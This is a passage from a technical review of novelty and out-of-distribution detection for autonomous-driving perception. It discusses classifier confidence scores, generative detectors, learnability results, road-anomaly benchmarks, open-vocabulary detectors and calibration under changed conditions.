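Balachandran started from a seemingly worse result, a detector's score of 0.326 on the memos, far below chance. The benchmark counted the memos as unknown even though the network and the detector had both learned from them, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911. The dog result doesn't have this flaw, since the network never trained on dogs, but the memo result shows how easily a benchmark error can be mistaken for a failure of the method.

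### Doubt about which label applies

Li and colleagues' other main argument is that scores based on logits indicate whether the classifier's output settles on one label, not whether the object belongs to any of the categories. The classifier can spread probability across several categories when the object belongs to one of them, and it can assign most of the probability to one category when the object belongs to none.

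Known images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one category, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and human annotators have marked which ones do. These photographs come from the same source as the training data, so by definition they are not novel. But classifiers were much more uncertain about them than about other known images, and scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A driving model could be similarly uncertain about a person pushing a bicycle, even if its training data contained many such people.

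A classifier can also confidently assign an image from an unknown class to a known one. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. The larger ImageNet networks had a similar problem with striped textures. Every logit-based score performed close to chance at distinguishing these textures from images of known classes.

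With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of unknown images on average across 14 ImageNet networks and the three collections of unknowns. The maximum logit was not reliably better. With ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, it missed 80.4% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, compared with 77.4% for softmax confidence. On textures it did better, missing 54.4% compared with 66.2%.

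The paper reports an even higher miss rate for text. BART, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences came from image captions instead of the training sources, the scores failed to flag about 95% of them, no better than guessing at that threshold. This result is less worrying than it looks, because the conditions changed but the same three labels still apply to the captions.

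### Training on outliers, adding a category and using ensembles

If a classifier has no reason to learn what makes unknown objects different, an obvious remedy is to show it some. Outlier exposure adds a set of unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known categories whenever it receives one. The training loss, which the network learns to minimize, has two parts:

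L = (average of −log p_y over known images) + α × (average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k over outliers)

Here y is the correct category of a known image, and α sets the weight given to outliers. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K categories a probability of 1/K.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5 and outliers from a collection of everyday photographs. Detection improved on most collections of new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training on images of known categories under changed conditions, such as added noise. A vehicle using this method could raise more alarms for e-scooters but also mislabel more pedestrians in fog.

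Another option is to keep the outliers but give them their own category. In a small test, a network learned two known categories, keyboard and porcupine, and an "unseen" category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "unseen" because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where one cannot assume that later unknowns will resemble the "unseen" training examples.

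Ensembles take a different approach. Several networks train on the same data from different starting points, and disagreement among them serves as the novelty score. The idea is to separate two sources of uncertainty:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I

H is entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, and I measures disagreement between networks. Suppose one network assigns all its probability to "cat" and another to "truck". Each has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so all the uncertainty is disagreement. If both networks instead gave an even split, the total would again be 0.69 but the disagreement would be zero. Researchers call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data could remove.

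Li and colleagues object to that definition. With unlimited data on cats and trucks, the uncertainty about the network's parameters would vanish, and so would the disagreement, but the network could still be shown a dog. They illustrated this with a simplified Bayesian method, which keeps a range of plausible parameters for the last layer only. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting unknowns, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

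The argument assumes that the training data eventually determines every parameter. That is reasonable for a last layer on top of fixed features, but less so for a whole network. Two large networks could agree about every cat and every truck and still disagree about dogs, because nothing in the data forces them to agree. Whether they do is an empirical question. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, defends using epistemic uncertainty and proposes a network that can assign belief to a set of categories, such as "cat or truck", without dividing it between them. The network outperformed traditional approaches at detecting unknown images. But in its CIFAR-10 tests, the unknown images came from separate datasets of house numbers and scenery, which makes them a weaker test than a held-back category like dogs.

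Li and colleagues also added a feature-based score to a logit-based one, in case each caught what the other missed. The combined score helped some networks on the texture collection but gave no clear advantage on the other two.

### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the known images without using their labels, so it can estimate an input's probability under that distribution, p(x), and flag improbable inputs. This seems to avoid both of the main objections, since training doesn't push the model to discard features that don't help distinguish cats from trucks.

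Li and colleagues reply that a low p(x) is not the same as novelty. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is unknown depends on the ratio p(x | unknown)/p(x), and the training data provides only the denominator. In their one-variable example, known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A bad model, with its mean set far below 0, flags larger values as more novel and reaches about 0.92. The bad model does better only because the unknowns lie mostly above 0. If they had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be about 0.08, while the perfect model would still get 0.86. The example proves that the best density model need not be the best detector, but it is hardly a reason to prefer a worse model when the unknowns could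 be anywhere.

Their experiments point to more practical difficulties. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a simple generative model of a network's features, and when they deliberately made this model fit the known data less well, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. A diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, detected wild species fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. The probabilities a model assigns also depend on the level of detail it learns. If half of the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will give a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, though both are familiar.

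Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, agree with the criticism of classifiers but are more hopeful about generative models. They trained a classifier to judge whether hospital EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) were normal, and trained a generative model on the same recordings without labels. They then altered test recordings to imitate plausible technical faults, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes.

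The classifier's scores mostly stayed close to chance. For recordings at double the expected sampling rate, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.383, while Signal in the Noise, a generative method that Bomatter and Gouk helped develop, reached 0.989. The method uses its model to convert a recording back into random noise, then checks whether the result has the statistical properties expected of such noise.

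Plain p(x) did much worse in some tests. After a filter removed the high frequencies from the signal, the generative model assigned higher probability to nearly every altered recording than to the real ones, for an AUROC of 0.016. A small change to the score, called typicality, fixed this. It measures how far −log p(x) is from its usual value in either direction, so it also flags unusually probable inputs, and its AUROC on the same recordings was 0.975. The model had therefore captured the difference, and the failure came largely from using p(x) as the score.

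The study also tested whether doubt and novelty are separate quantities, by letting the system decline to judge some recordings:

| What the system rejects | Accuracy on ordinary recordings | Accuracy when half are altered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Recordings with low softmax confidence | 83.8% | 69.3% |
| Recordings that Signal in the Noise flags | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% |

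Softmax confidence identified the ordinary recordings that the classifier was likely to get wrong, but was little help against the altered ones. Signal in the Noise did the reverse. This is good evidence for the distinction Li and colleagues draw, and suggests using both signals together. It is weaker evidence that a generative model would flag a new kind of road user, because the alterations changed only the recording conditions and didn't introduce a new category.

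### More accurate classifiers and larger ones

Vaze and colleagues' results come closest to contradicting the whole argument. In open-set experiments across the standard benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between classifiers' accuracy on the known categories and their AUROC for rejecting the held-back ones.

Longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and a few other standard improvements raised the AUROC of plain softmax confidence from a previously reported 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10, with six categories known and four unknown. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown, it rose from 0.577 to 0.827. With the maximum logit as the score, ordinary classifiers trained this way matched or beat specialized open-set methods on most benchmarks. Much of the apparent progress in the field may therefore have come from better classifiers.

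Part of the 0.95 correlation probably reflects differences between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. On ImageNet alone, across networks of many designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was almost perfect.

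Krumpl and colleagues tested the link more strictly by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in training method. Among networks up to about 76% accurate, the level of the original ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting unknowns, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08. The paper describes this as a rise followed by a fall, though −0.08 is so small that "levels off" might be more accurate. Some recent training methods that raise accuracy, including ones that blend several images into one, narrowed the range of the maximum logits, which made known and unknown images harder to tell apart. None of the detection methods they tested worked best for every network.

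Another result also suggests that softmax confidence measures doubt. It separated unknown images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified known images with an AUROC of only 0.68. GRAM's AUROC was 0.90 in both cases.

These findings are compatible with the dog experiment. To become more accurate on 1,000 categories, a network has to learn finer distinctions, some of which will also help it separate unknown objects from known ones. A network with three dissimilar categories can reach 95% accuracy without learning such distinctions. Driving systems often use short category lists, so the dog experiment may be the better guide to how they behave, unless their networks learn richer features some other way.

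Pretraining on large image collections is the usual way to get such features, and Li and colleagues accept that it generally improves detection. Using the maximum logit, the largest network they tested missed 44.8% of ImageNet-OOD and 34.4% of textures, while ResNet-50 missed 80.4% and 54.4%. But some results overstate how well large networks detect unknown classes. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a bigger collection, ImageNet-21K, and networks pretrained on that collection, which had already seen the supposedly unknown categories, did much better at detecting them. Vaze and colleagues report the same problem with a vision transformer in their own tests. This exposure may be useful to a developer, because a network that saw e-scooters in pretraining could well be better at separating them from pedestrians. But the score is weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a kind of vehicle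 that did not exist when the pretraining images were collected.

On the harder ImageNet test of Vaze and colleagues, even a strong classifier, with 78.8% accuracy, had an AUROC of 0.728, which means it ranked more than a quarter of the pairs of known and unknown images in the wrong order. The researchers warn against relying exclusively on such models in practice, and give autonomous driving as a case where forcing every object into a known category could be unsafe.

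### When detection can be learned

Some of the difficulty doesn't depend on the choice of network or score. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when any algorithm could learn to detect unknown inputs from known examples alone. They define the risk of a classifier h as a weighted average of its errors on known and unknown inputs:

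R(h) = (1 − α) R_known(h) + α R_unknown(h)

Here α is the share of unknown inputs, which nobody knows in advance. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm A, given n known examples S, gets close to the lowest possible risk in every situation under consideration:

E[R(A(S)) − min_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows

Ordinary classification can meet this kind of standard for any data distribution if the set of possible classifiers is not too rich. Fang and colleagues prove that detection cannot meet it in general when known and unknown inputs can overlap, and that under some conditions detection cannot meet it even when they never overlap.

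Different situations can produce the same training data. A training set might show only pedestrians who are standing or walking. People in wheelchairs might also count as pedestrians but happen to be missing from the sample, or they might be a separate category that the developer left out. The algorithm receives the same examples in both cases, so it must treat a wheelchair user the same way in both, and in one of them it will be wrong. More images of walking pedestrians would not show which case is true.

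The theory also includes cases where detection is learnable, such as when the known and unknown images clearly differ in both their labels and their style. This fits the experiments, where detectors often do well on unknowns from a very different source. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. They ask whether detection becomes possible with enough examples when the number required may differ from one situation to the next. This turned several negative results into positive ones:

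| Assumption | Possible with enough examples? | Can one sample size cover every situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs never overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The result in the second row follows because, if every unknown input is more than τ from every known one, anything within τ of a training example must be known. A detector can therefore accept those inputs and flag everything else. It will never miss an unknown, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the region of known inputs.

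Filling in that region can take an enormous number of examples. Five evenly spaced points put every position on a line of length 1 within 0.1 of a point. A grid with the same spacing in ten dimensions needs 5¹⁰ points, nearly 10 million, and image features often have hundreds of dimensions. The gap must also exist in the representation the detector uses. Photographs of dogs and cats differ in many ways, but they almost entirely overlapped in the features of the network that had learned only airplanes, cats and trucks.

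## Unknown objects in road scenes

The classifiers in those experiments usually had to identify only the main subject of a photograph, but a driving network must also find the objects in a street scene. A semantic segmentation network does this by assigning a category to every pixel, including the road and the sky, so an unknown object always gets some label. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence. An object detector instead draws boxes around what it identifies as objects. It can miss an unknown object entirely, leaving no box to score for novelty.

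### The main benchmarks

Most tests count an object as unknown, or an anomaly, if it fits none of the 19 evaluation categories in Cityscapes, a collection of European street images. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports this definition in a survey of 16 datasets.

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) tests the detection of lost cargo, using footage of 37 types of object, such as pallets and balls, on roads in 13 settings. Nine of the 35 objects in the test footage do not appear in the training footage. Researchers later began to train on Cityscapes and use Lost and Found only for testing, but Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as anomalies, and both appear in Cityscapes.

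For one part of Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues used real photographs and excluded children and bicycles from the unknown objects. For another, they pasted cut-out pictures of animals, furniture and aircraft into Cityscapes images. A network might detect the pasting rather than the object, so the real photographs serve as a check on the artificial images. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used only real photographs, in two tracks. Both benchmarks keep their test labels private so that developers cannot tune a method to them.

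*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) selects scenes from three existing driving datasets. An object qualified if it blocked or was about to block the vehicle's path, and was either an uncommon kind of object or an odd example of a common kind. CODA has 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, and more than 90% of them are of uncommon kinds.

| Dataset | What counts as unknown | Images | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
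| Lost and Found | Small hazards on the road, plus children and bicycles | 2,104, about half of them for testing | Pixels and objects found |
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects pasted into Cityscapes images | 1,000 test, 30 public | Average precision and false alarm rate at 95% detection, by pixel |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Lost and Found objects outside the Cityscapes categories | 275 test, 100 public | Same as Fishyscapes Static |
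| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Anything outside the Cityscapes categories, anywhere in the image | 100 test, 10 public | Same as Fishyscapes Static, plus whole regions found |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Any object on the road, known or unknown | 327 test, 30 public | Same as the anomaly track |
| CODA | Uncommon or odd objects in the vehicle's way | 1,500 | Average recall of boxes |

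### Scores by pixel and by object

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, and average precision summarizes it over all thresholds. Blum and colleagues prefer it to AUROC because unknown objects take up so little of each image. On the obstacle track, a million pixels include about 1,200 of obstacle and 391,000 of road, and the rest are not scored. In 2021, the best method on this track wrongly flagged only 0.8% of road pixels when set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels. Per million pixels, it would correctly flag 1,140 obstacle pixels and wrongly flag about 3,100 road pixels, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged pixels would be ordinary road.

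Maximized entropy, a form of outlier exposure, trains a network to be uncertain about objects from unrelated images. Chan and colleagues compared it with other methods on networks trained on Cityscapes. On the anomaly track, its average precision was 85.5%, against 28.0% for softmax confidence, 20.0% for the Mahalanobis distance and 17.7% for an ensemble. Those three scores were designed for whole photographs and transferred badly to pixels. At 95% detection, their false alarm rates were between 72% and 91%, compared with 15.0% for maximized entropy.

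Results look worse when scored by object than by pixel, because a few large objects can dominate a pixel score. Chan and colleagues also counted an obstacle as found only if its overlap with the flagged area exceeded half of their combined area. By that standard, maximized entropy missed 177 of the 388 obstacles. It also flagged 158 regions that lay mostly or entirely on clear road. These results are five years old, but the gap between object and pixel scores is a reason for caution with any newer pixel score.

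### A 2026 test with few training images

Softmax confidence also did poorly in a recent test on Lost and Found. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) needed a network that could pick out the rideable trail and indicate where its labels were unreliable. They trained a small network on the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that they left unchanged. One output labels the pixels. Another reconstructs the DINOv3 features, and the similarity between the reconstruction and the original serves as the confidence score, since unfamiliar features should be harder to reconstruct.

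To test this on unseen obstacles, they trained their network and two standard ones, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B0, on 200 Cityscapes images, then ran all three on the 1,111 Lost and Found test images that contain obstacles. The figures below are the share of obstacle pixels that each network labelled as drivable.

| Network | With 3 categories | With 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's network | 35.0% | 56% |
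| DeepLabV3+ | 60.2% | 77% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 69.4% | 63% |

All of these percentages measure how often a network's label was dangerous when the network had to choose one, before any filtering by confidence. They are not novelty-detection rates. Reducing the categories to three (drivable, not drivable and background) makes the task easier in principle, because a pallet then has a correct label even if the network has never encountered one. This helped two of the networks but not SegFormer-B0.

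To reach a 95% true positive rate with three categories, both standard networks needed a softmax confidence threshold of 1.0, the maximum, which left no room for adjustment. The robot's network needed only 0.72. A false positive in this test is an obstacle pixel accepted as drivable, so a true positive is presumably a drivable pixel accepted as such. The result is good evidence that softmax confidence clusters near 1 on road scenes. It is weaker evidence of how well the best methods perform, because Jenelten and colleagues were not aiming for state-of-the-art detection and the standard networks had to adapt millions of parameters from only 200 images.

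### Why detectors miss unknown objects

Standard object detectors tested on CODA in 2022 missed most of its objects. The best of them, a RetinaNet trained on the American driving dataset BDD100K, had a mean average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's own images. Average recall is the share of objects that the detector boxes, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how well the box must fit. Even under a lenient rule, no detector found much more than a quarter of the objects. The low recall reflects missing or badly fitting boxes rather than wrong labels, because the scoring ignored categories and gave credit even when a detector boxed a dog and called it a pedestrian.

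Detectors miss unknown objects partly because of how they learn. During training, a detector compares many candidate regions with hand-drawn boxes. A region that matches a box becomes an example of an object, and nearly everything else becomes an example of background. If a training image contains an unlabelled pushchair, the detector learns to ignore pushchairs. It does not learn to ignore kinds of objects that appear in no training image, but it may still miss them because it has learned only the features that distinguish its own categories.

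Li, Chen and colleagues also tested ORE, an open-world detector that can label an object "unknown". Its average recall was 3.4% on the novel classes, compared with 18.5% on the common ones. Recall on the novel classes was this low even though ORE had extra help from a labelled validation set, which it used to learn how its energy scores differ between known and unknown objects.

CODA provides evidence that detectors can miss unknown objects in the road, but it probably overstates how often they do so on an ordinary street. Most of its scenes come from an automatic search of a million-scene dataset. The search discarded any object that an existing detector had recognized as a common one, so the remaining scenes favour objects that are hard to detect. The same RetinaNet had an average recall of only 10.2% on this part of CODA. Differences in cities and cameras explain some of that low recall,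 since recall on common categories also fell, by more than 21 percentage points on average.

### Scoring whether a region is occupied

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, treat failure to detect an unknown object as the main problem. They argue that mislabelling the object may still lead to much the same driving decision, while overlooking it can be more critical. The Tempe crash is a partial counterexample, since the labels there determined the forecasts, but a system can't forecast an object's movement until it has detected the object.

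Their system, UNCOVER, adds two outputs to YOLOX, a fast standard detector. One is an extra category for unknown objects. To train it, they mix street images with everyday photographs from COCO or LVIS, two large collections with many more labelled categories, and assign every object outside the driving categories to "unknown". The other output is an occupancy score, which estimates how much of a box contains objects of any kind. For a predicted box B and labelled boxes G_1 to G_n, the training target is:

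t = area of B that lies inside any of G_1, …, G_n / total area of B

Suppose the detector draws a box of 40 by 40 pixels entirely inside a lorry's box of 200 by 100. Intersection over union, a common measure of box quality, divides the overlap by the combined area, giving 1,600/20,000, or 0.08. A detector that relies on this measure will tend to discard the box. The occupancy target, however, is 1, because the lorry fills the whole small box. Unfamiliar objects are likely to get poorly fitting boxes, so a detector is more likely to keep those boxes if its score tolerates a bad fit.

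In use, UNCOVER first keeps the boxes that pass YOLOX's normal quality score. It then recovers any rejected box with a high enough occupancy score and labels it unknown. In one comparison on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this gave 58.6% recall, compared with 48.6% when using YOLOX's own objectness score to recover boxes. The extra category contributed more than the occupancy score on this dataset, as recall fell to 48.1% without the category and 55.8% without occupancy. Occupancy contributed more on the harder unknown objects in Cityscapes, which are often small and partly hidden. Recall there was 15.7% with both, 13.6% without the category and 8.4% without occupancy.

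A shadow or a painted marking can also resemble an object, so Schmarje and colleagues added a filter based on depth. The distance to a flat road changes steadily from the bottom of a box to the top, while most of an upright object is at about the same distance. The filter rejects a box if depth hardly changes in less than 30% of its pixels. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it removed about a quarter of UNCOVER's false alarms on the road without lowering recall. Results on Cityscapes were mixed, and false alarms rose for two of the six detectors tested. The scoring covers the top 100 unknown boxes in each image, so another false box can replace a rejected one. The filter was also less reliable when the depth came from a single camera instead of a stereo pair.

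All of UNCOVER's recall figures depend on that allowance of 100 boxes. A vehicle could not brake for 100 candidates in every frame, so recall would probably be lower at a usable alarm rate.

### Finding obstacles by their shape

Depth can also do the detecting, with no list of categories at all. The method that Pinggera and colleagues published with Lost and Found divides the image from a stereo camera into small patches. For each patch it finds the road-like plane and the upright plane that best explain the two camera views, I, and compares their likelihoods:

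ln p(I | best upright plane) − ln p(I | best road plane) > ln γ

If the difference exceeds the threshold, the method classifies the patch as part of an obstacle. It detected obstacles as little as 5 cm high at a distance of 20 m, with few false alarms. It needs enough visible texture to match the two views, and it works only where the obstacle rises above the road surface.

Li, Chen and colleagues used lidar in a similar way to find candidates for CODA. Their procedure removes the points at ground level, groups the remaining points into objects, then uses camera networks to discard buildings, vegetation and common road users. They tested it on the part of CODA they had assembled without it. Under the lenient rule for how closely a box must fit an object, the procedure found 44.9% of the large unusual objects and 23.8% of the medium-sized ones, while Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found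 8.3% and 6.7%. Two anomaly-detection methods based on camera images found 17.7% and 21.8% of the large objects.

These are strong results for fairly simple geometry, and they suggest that the low camera-only scores on CODA understate what a vehicle with lidar could detect. Geometry helps much less with identifying the object. A cluster of points gives an object's position and size but does not, on its own, show whether it is a crate or a crouching child.

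### Detectors that search for names

An open-vocabulary detector avoids a category list fixed at training time. It learns from images paired with text, and an operator gives it a list of names to search for at the time of use. The operator can add "delivery robot" without retraining the detector, which is useful once someone knows that delivery robots exist. But the detector still searches only for the names on its list, so its set of categories is closed, though easy to edit.

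Schmarje and colleagues tested two such detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. They compiled 57 names beyond the usual driving categories by asking ChatGPT for things that might appear on a road and drawing on Cityscapes' description of its unlabelled objects. The table compares the detectors' recall with these names to the recall of UNCOVER and of RPL, an anomaly segmentation method.

| Method | Frames per second | Unknown objects in Cityscapes | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track |
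|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 6.1 | 30.5% | 74.0% | 93.3% |
| RPL | 3.3 | 20.8% | 70.2% | 84.4% |
| UNCOVER, trained on Cityscapes | 26.3 | 15.7% | 58.6% | 77.8% |
| UNCOVER, trained on BDD100K | 26.3 | 17.9% | 55.8% | 88.9% |
| YOLO-World | 30.6 | 12.2% | 33.7% | 62.2% |

Grounding DINO was the most sensitive detector in these 2024 tests, but it processed only about six images a second. YOLO-World was fast enough for driving but found far fewer objects. Schmarje and colleagues say UNCOVER was often within 10% of Grounding DINO, though the gap was more than 15 percentage points on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. They report 100% recall for several detectors on the anomaly track, but every figure for that track is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that it contained only 16 objects.

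The names on the list matched the test objects well. Lost and Found consists largely of things like boxes, balls, toys and pallets, and the list included all four words. It also included "electric scooter" and "helicopter", but not "delivery robot". Grounding DINO's 74% is therefore its recall with a list that already named most of the test objects. Broad entries such as "animal" and "road obstacle" could help with the rest, but the results do not separate detections under broad names from those under specific ones, so they do not show how well a broad name works for something nobody thought to list.

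A vision-language model could generate the list from the scene. Jenelten and colleagues describe a hiking robot, developed by Miki (2025), in which such a model processes a camera image every ten seconds and outputs object names with risk values. An open-vocabulary network then locates those objects in the image. Ten seconds may be enough for a walking robot, but a car at 45 mph covers about 200 m in that time. The model must also detect the strange object. In the VOLA test described earlier, even the best prompted vision-language model often misjudged how vulnerable things in the scene were.

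A longer list of classes or a faster model would reduce these gaps, but the detector would still have no way to report something outside that list. Novelty scores and occupancy scores are meant to provide one.

### Lost cargo and few moving actors

These benchmarks are better at measuring how models handle debris than how they handle new kinds of road users. Bogdoll and colleagues explain that unusual objects are rare in ordinary traffic, so researchers mostly have to place them by hand, and they cannot stage situations that would put people in danger. Researchers can therefore photograph a soft toy in the carriageway, but not a person riding an unfamiliar vehicle into the path of a moving car.

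Lost and Found had few moving actors, and correcting its labelling errors left even fewer, because it removed children and bicycles, which had been wrongly labelled as unknown categories. Two later collections that Bogdoll and colleagues describe, Street Obstacle Sequences and CARLA-WildLife, contain no people or vehicles other than the camera car and the placed objects. CODA includes animals and unusual cyclists, but most of its objects are traffic cones and barriers. In most parts of CODA and its 2022 extension, most anomalies are at the side of the road and have little relation to the vehicle's path. The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan includes cows, horses and tractors, but it has only 100 images.

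Two less prominent datasets come closer to testing a new kind of actor. Both use ordinary street images and withhold whole categories from training. BDD-Anomaly withholds motorcycles, bicycles and trains, and has 810 test images. Vistas-NP withholds every category associated with humans and has more than 11,000. Bogdoll and colleagues rightly object that such objects are not rare in the real world, but this matters little here, because a network that has never trained on a person is in much the same position as one that has never trained on an e-scooter rider. The images also show the withheld actors in real traffic. A greater weakness is that people and bicycles may differ from the remaining categories more than an e-scooter rider differs from a pedestrian.

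All of these datasets test whether a system finds the object in an image. Some include video, but the scores described here do not measure whether the system predicts where the object will go next. A system could therefore do well on every benchmark in this section and still forecast that an unknown object will stay still, which is reasonable for a lost pallet but was wrong for Elaine Herzberg.

### Unseen and unlabelled objects

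A high score can also depend on what appeared in the training images. In *Open-set object detection*, Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) distinguish between unseen objects, which appear in no training image, and unlabelled ones, which appear without a bounding box. Their example of an unseen object is an electric scooter that is absent from an autonomous vehicle's training data. A common benchmark trains on the 20 categories of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and counts 60 further categories from COCO as unknown. Many of the training photographs contain unlabelled objects from those 60 categories.

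The difference affects which methods seem to work. OW-DETR, an open-world detector, looks for unlabelled regions of a training image that produce a strong response and trains on them as "unknown". This can work only if the training images contain objects worth finding. When Schmarje and colleagues trained OW-DETR on Cityscapes, it found just 5.0% of the objects in Fishyscapes Lost & Found. They suspect it needed more training data. Another possible reason is that Cityscapes contains few objects resembling the lost cargo.

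Some of UNCOVER's own tests use unlabelled objects too. On BDD100K, the "unknown" objects were traffic signs and traffic lights, whose labels the researchers had left out of training. Signs and lights appear in a large share of street images, so UNCOVER's 84.4% recall on them after training on BDD100K indicates little about how well it would detect a kind of object that is new to the streets.

Auxiliary training images, like pretraining on ImageNet-21K, can make a high score weaker evidence of how a method handles truly new kinds of object. COCO includes all 20 Pascal VOC categories, and the objects pasted into Fishyscapes Static come from 12 of them. A method that uses COCO's objects as training outliers, as RPL does, may therefore have trained on every kind of object treated as unknown in this test.

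Ammar and colleagues built OpenImagesRoad, a road benchmark that avoids the overlap. It has about 228,000 images with labels arranged in a hierarchy. Within each broad group, the more frequent classes are known and the rarer ones unknown, for a total of 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Images containing unknown objects are used only for validation or testing. The hierarchy also defines which objects a detector should find. Without it, a tree or a jacket would count as an unknown object just as a scooter does. But the benchmark covers only new members of familiar groups, and detecting anything outside those groups counts as an error.

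## Confidence that stops matching accuracy when conditions change

A vehicle would need a separate novelty score less if its planner could rely on the classifier's confidence. If labels with 60% confidence were wrong 40% of the time, the planner could allow for that by slowing down or preparing for more than one kind of movement. Developers can measure this match between confidence and accuracy, called calibration, and can often improve it with little effort. But they normally do both with the categories and conditions the model was trained on, and the calibration may not hold for others.

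### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

No test set is large enough to check every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the n test predictions into M bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions |B_m| in each bin:

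ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, all at 90% confidence, and 900 are right. Accuracy equals confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Now add 100 objects of an unseen category, which the model also labels with 90% confidence. All 100 labels are wrong, because the correct category is not among those the model can choose from. Accuracy falls to 900/1,100, or about 82%, while confidence stays at 90%, so the ECE rises to about 8 percentage points.

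That average comes entirely from the 100 unseen objects, on which the model's confidence is 90 points too high. The model is still perfectly calibrated on the original 1,000. With one unseen object instead of 100, the ECE would be only about 0.1 points, though the model would be just as overconfident about that object. A low ECE on a large test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on rare kinds of actor.

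### Temperature scaling

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

confidence = max_k [exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)]

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For the e-scooter rider from earlier, T = 2 changes the probabilities of pedestrian, cyclist and car from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The label is still "pedestrian", since dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest.

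Developers choose T after training, using labelled validation images that the network did not train on. They pick the value that minimizes the average of −log p_y, where y is the correct category. By adjusting this single number, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, from 16.5% to 1.3%. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, it fell from 5.5% to 1.9%.

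They also found that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated, but this has not held up as a general rule. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found more accurate networks to be generally better calibrated and easier to correct, though changed conditions remain difficult.

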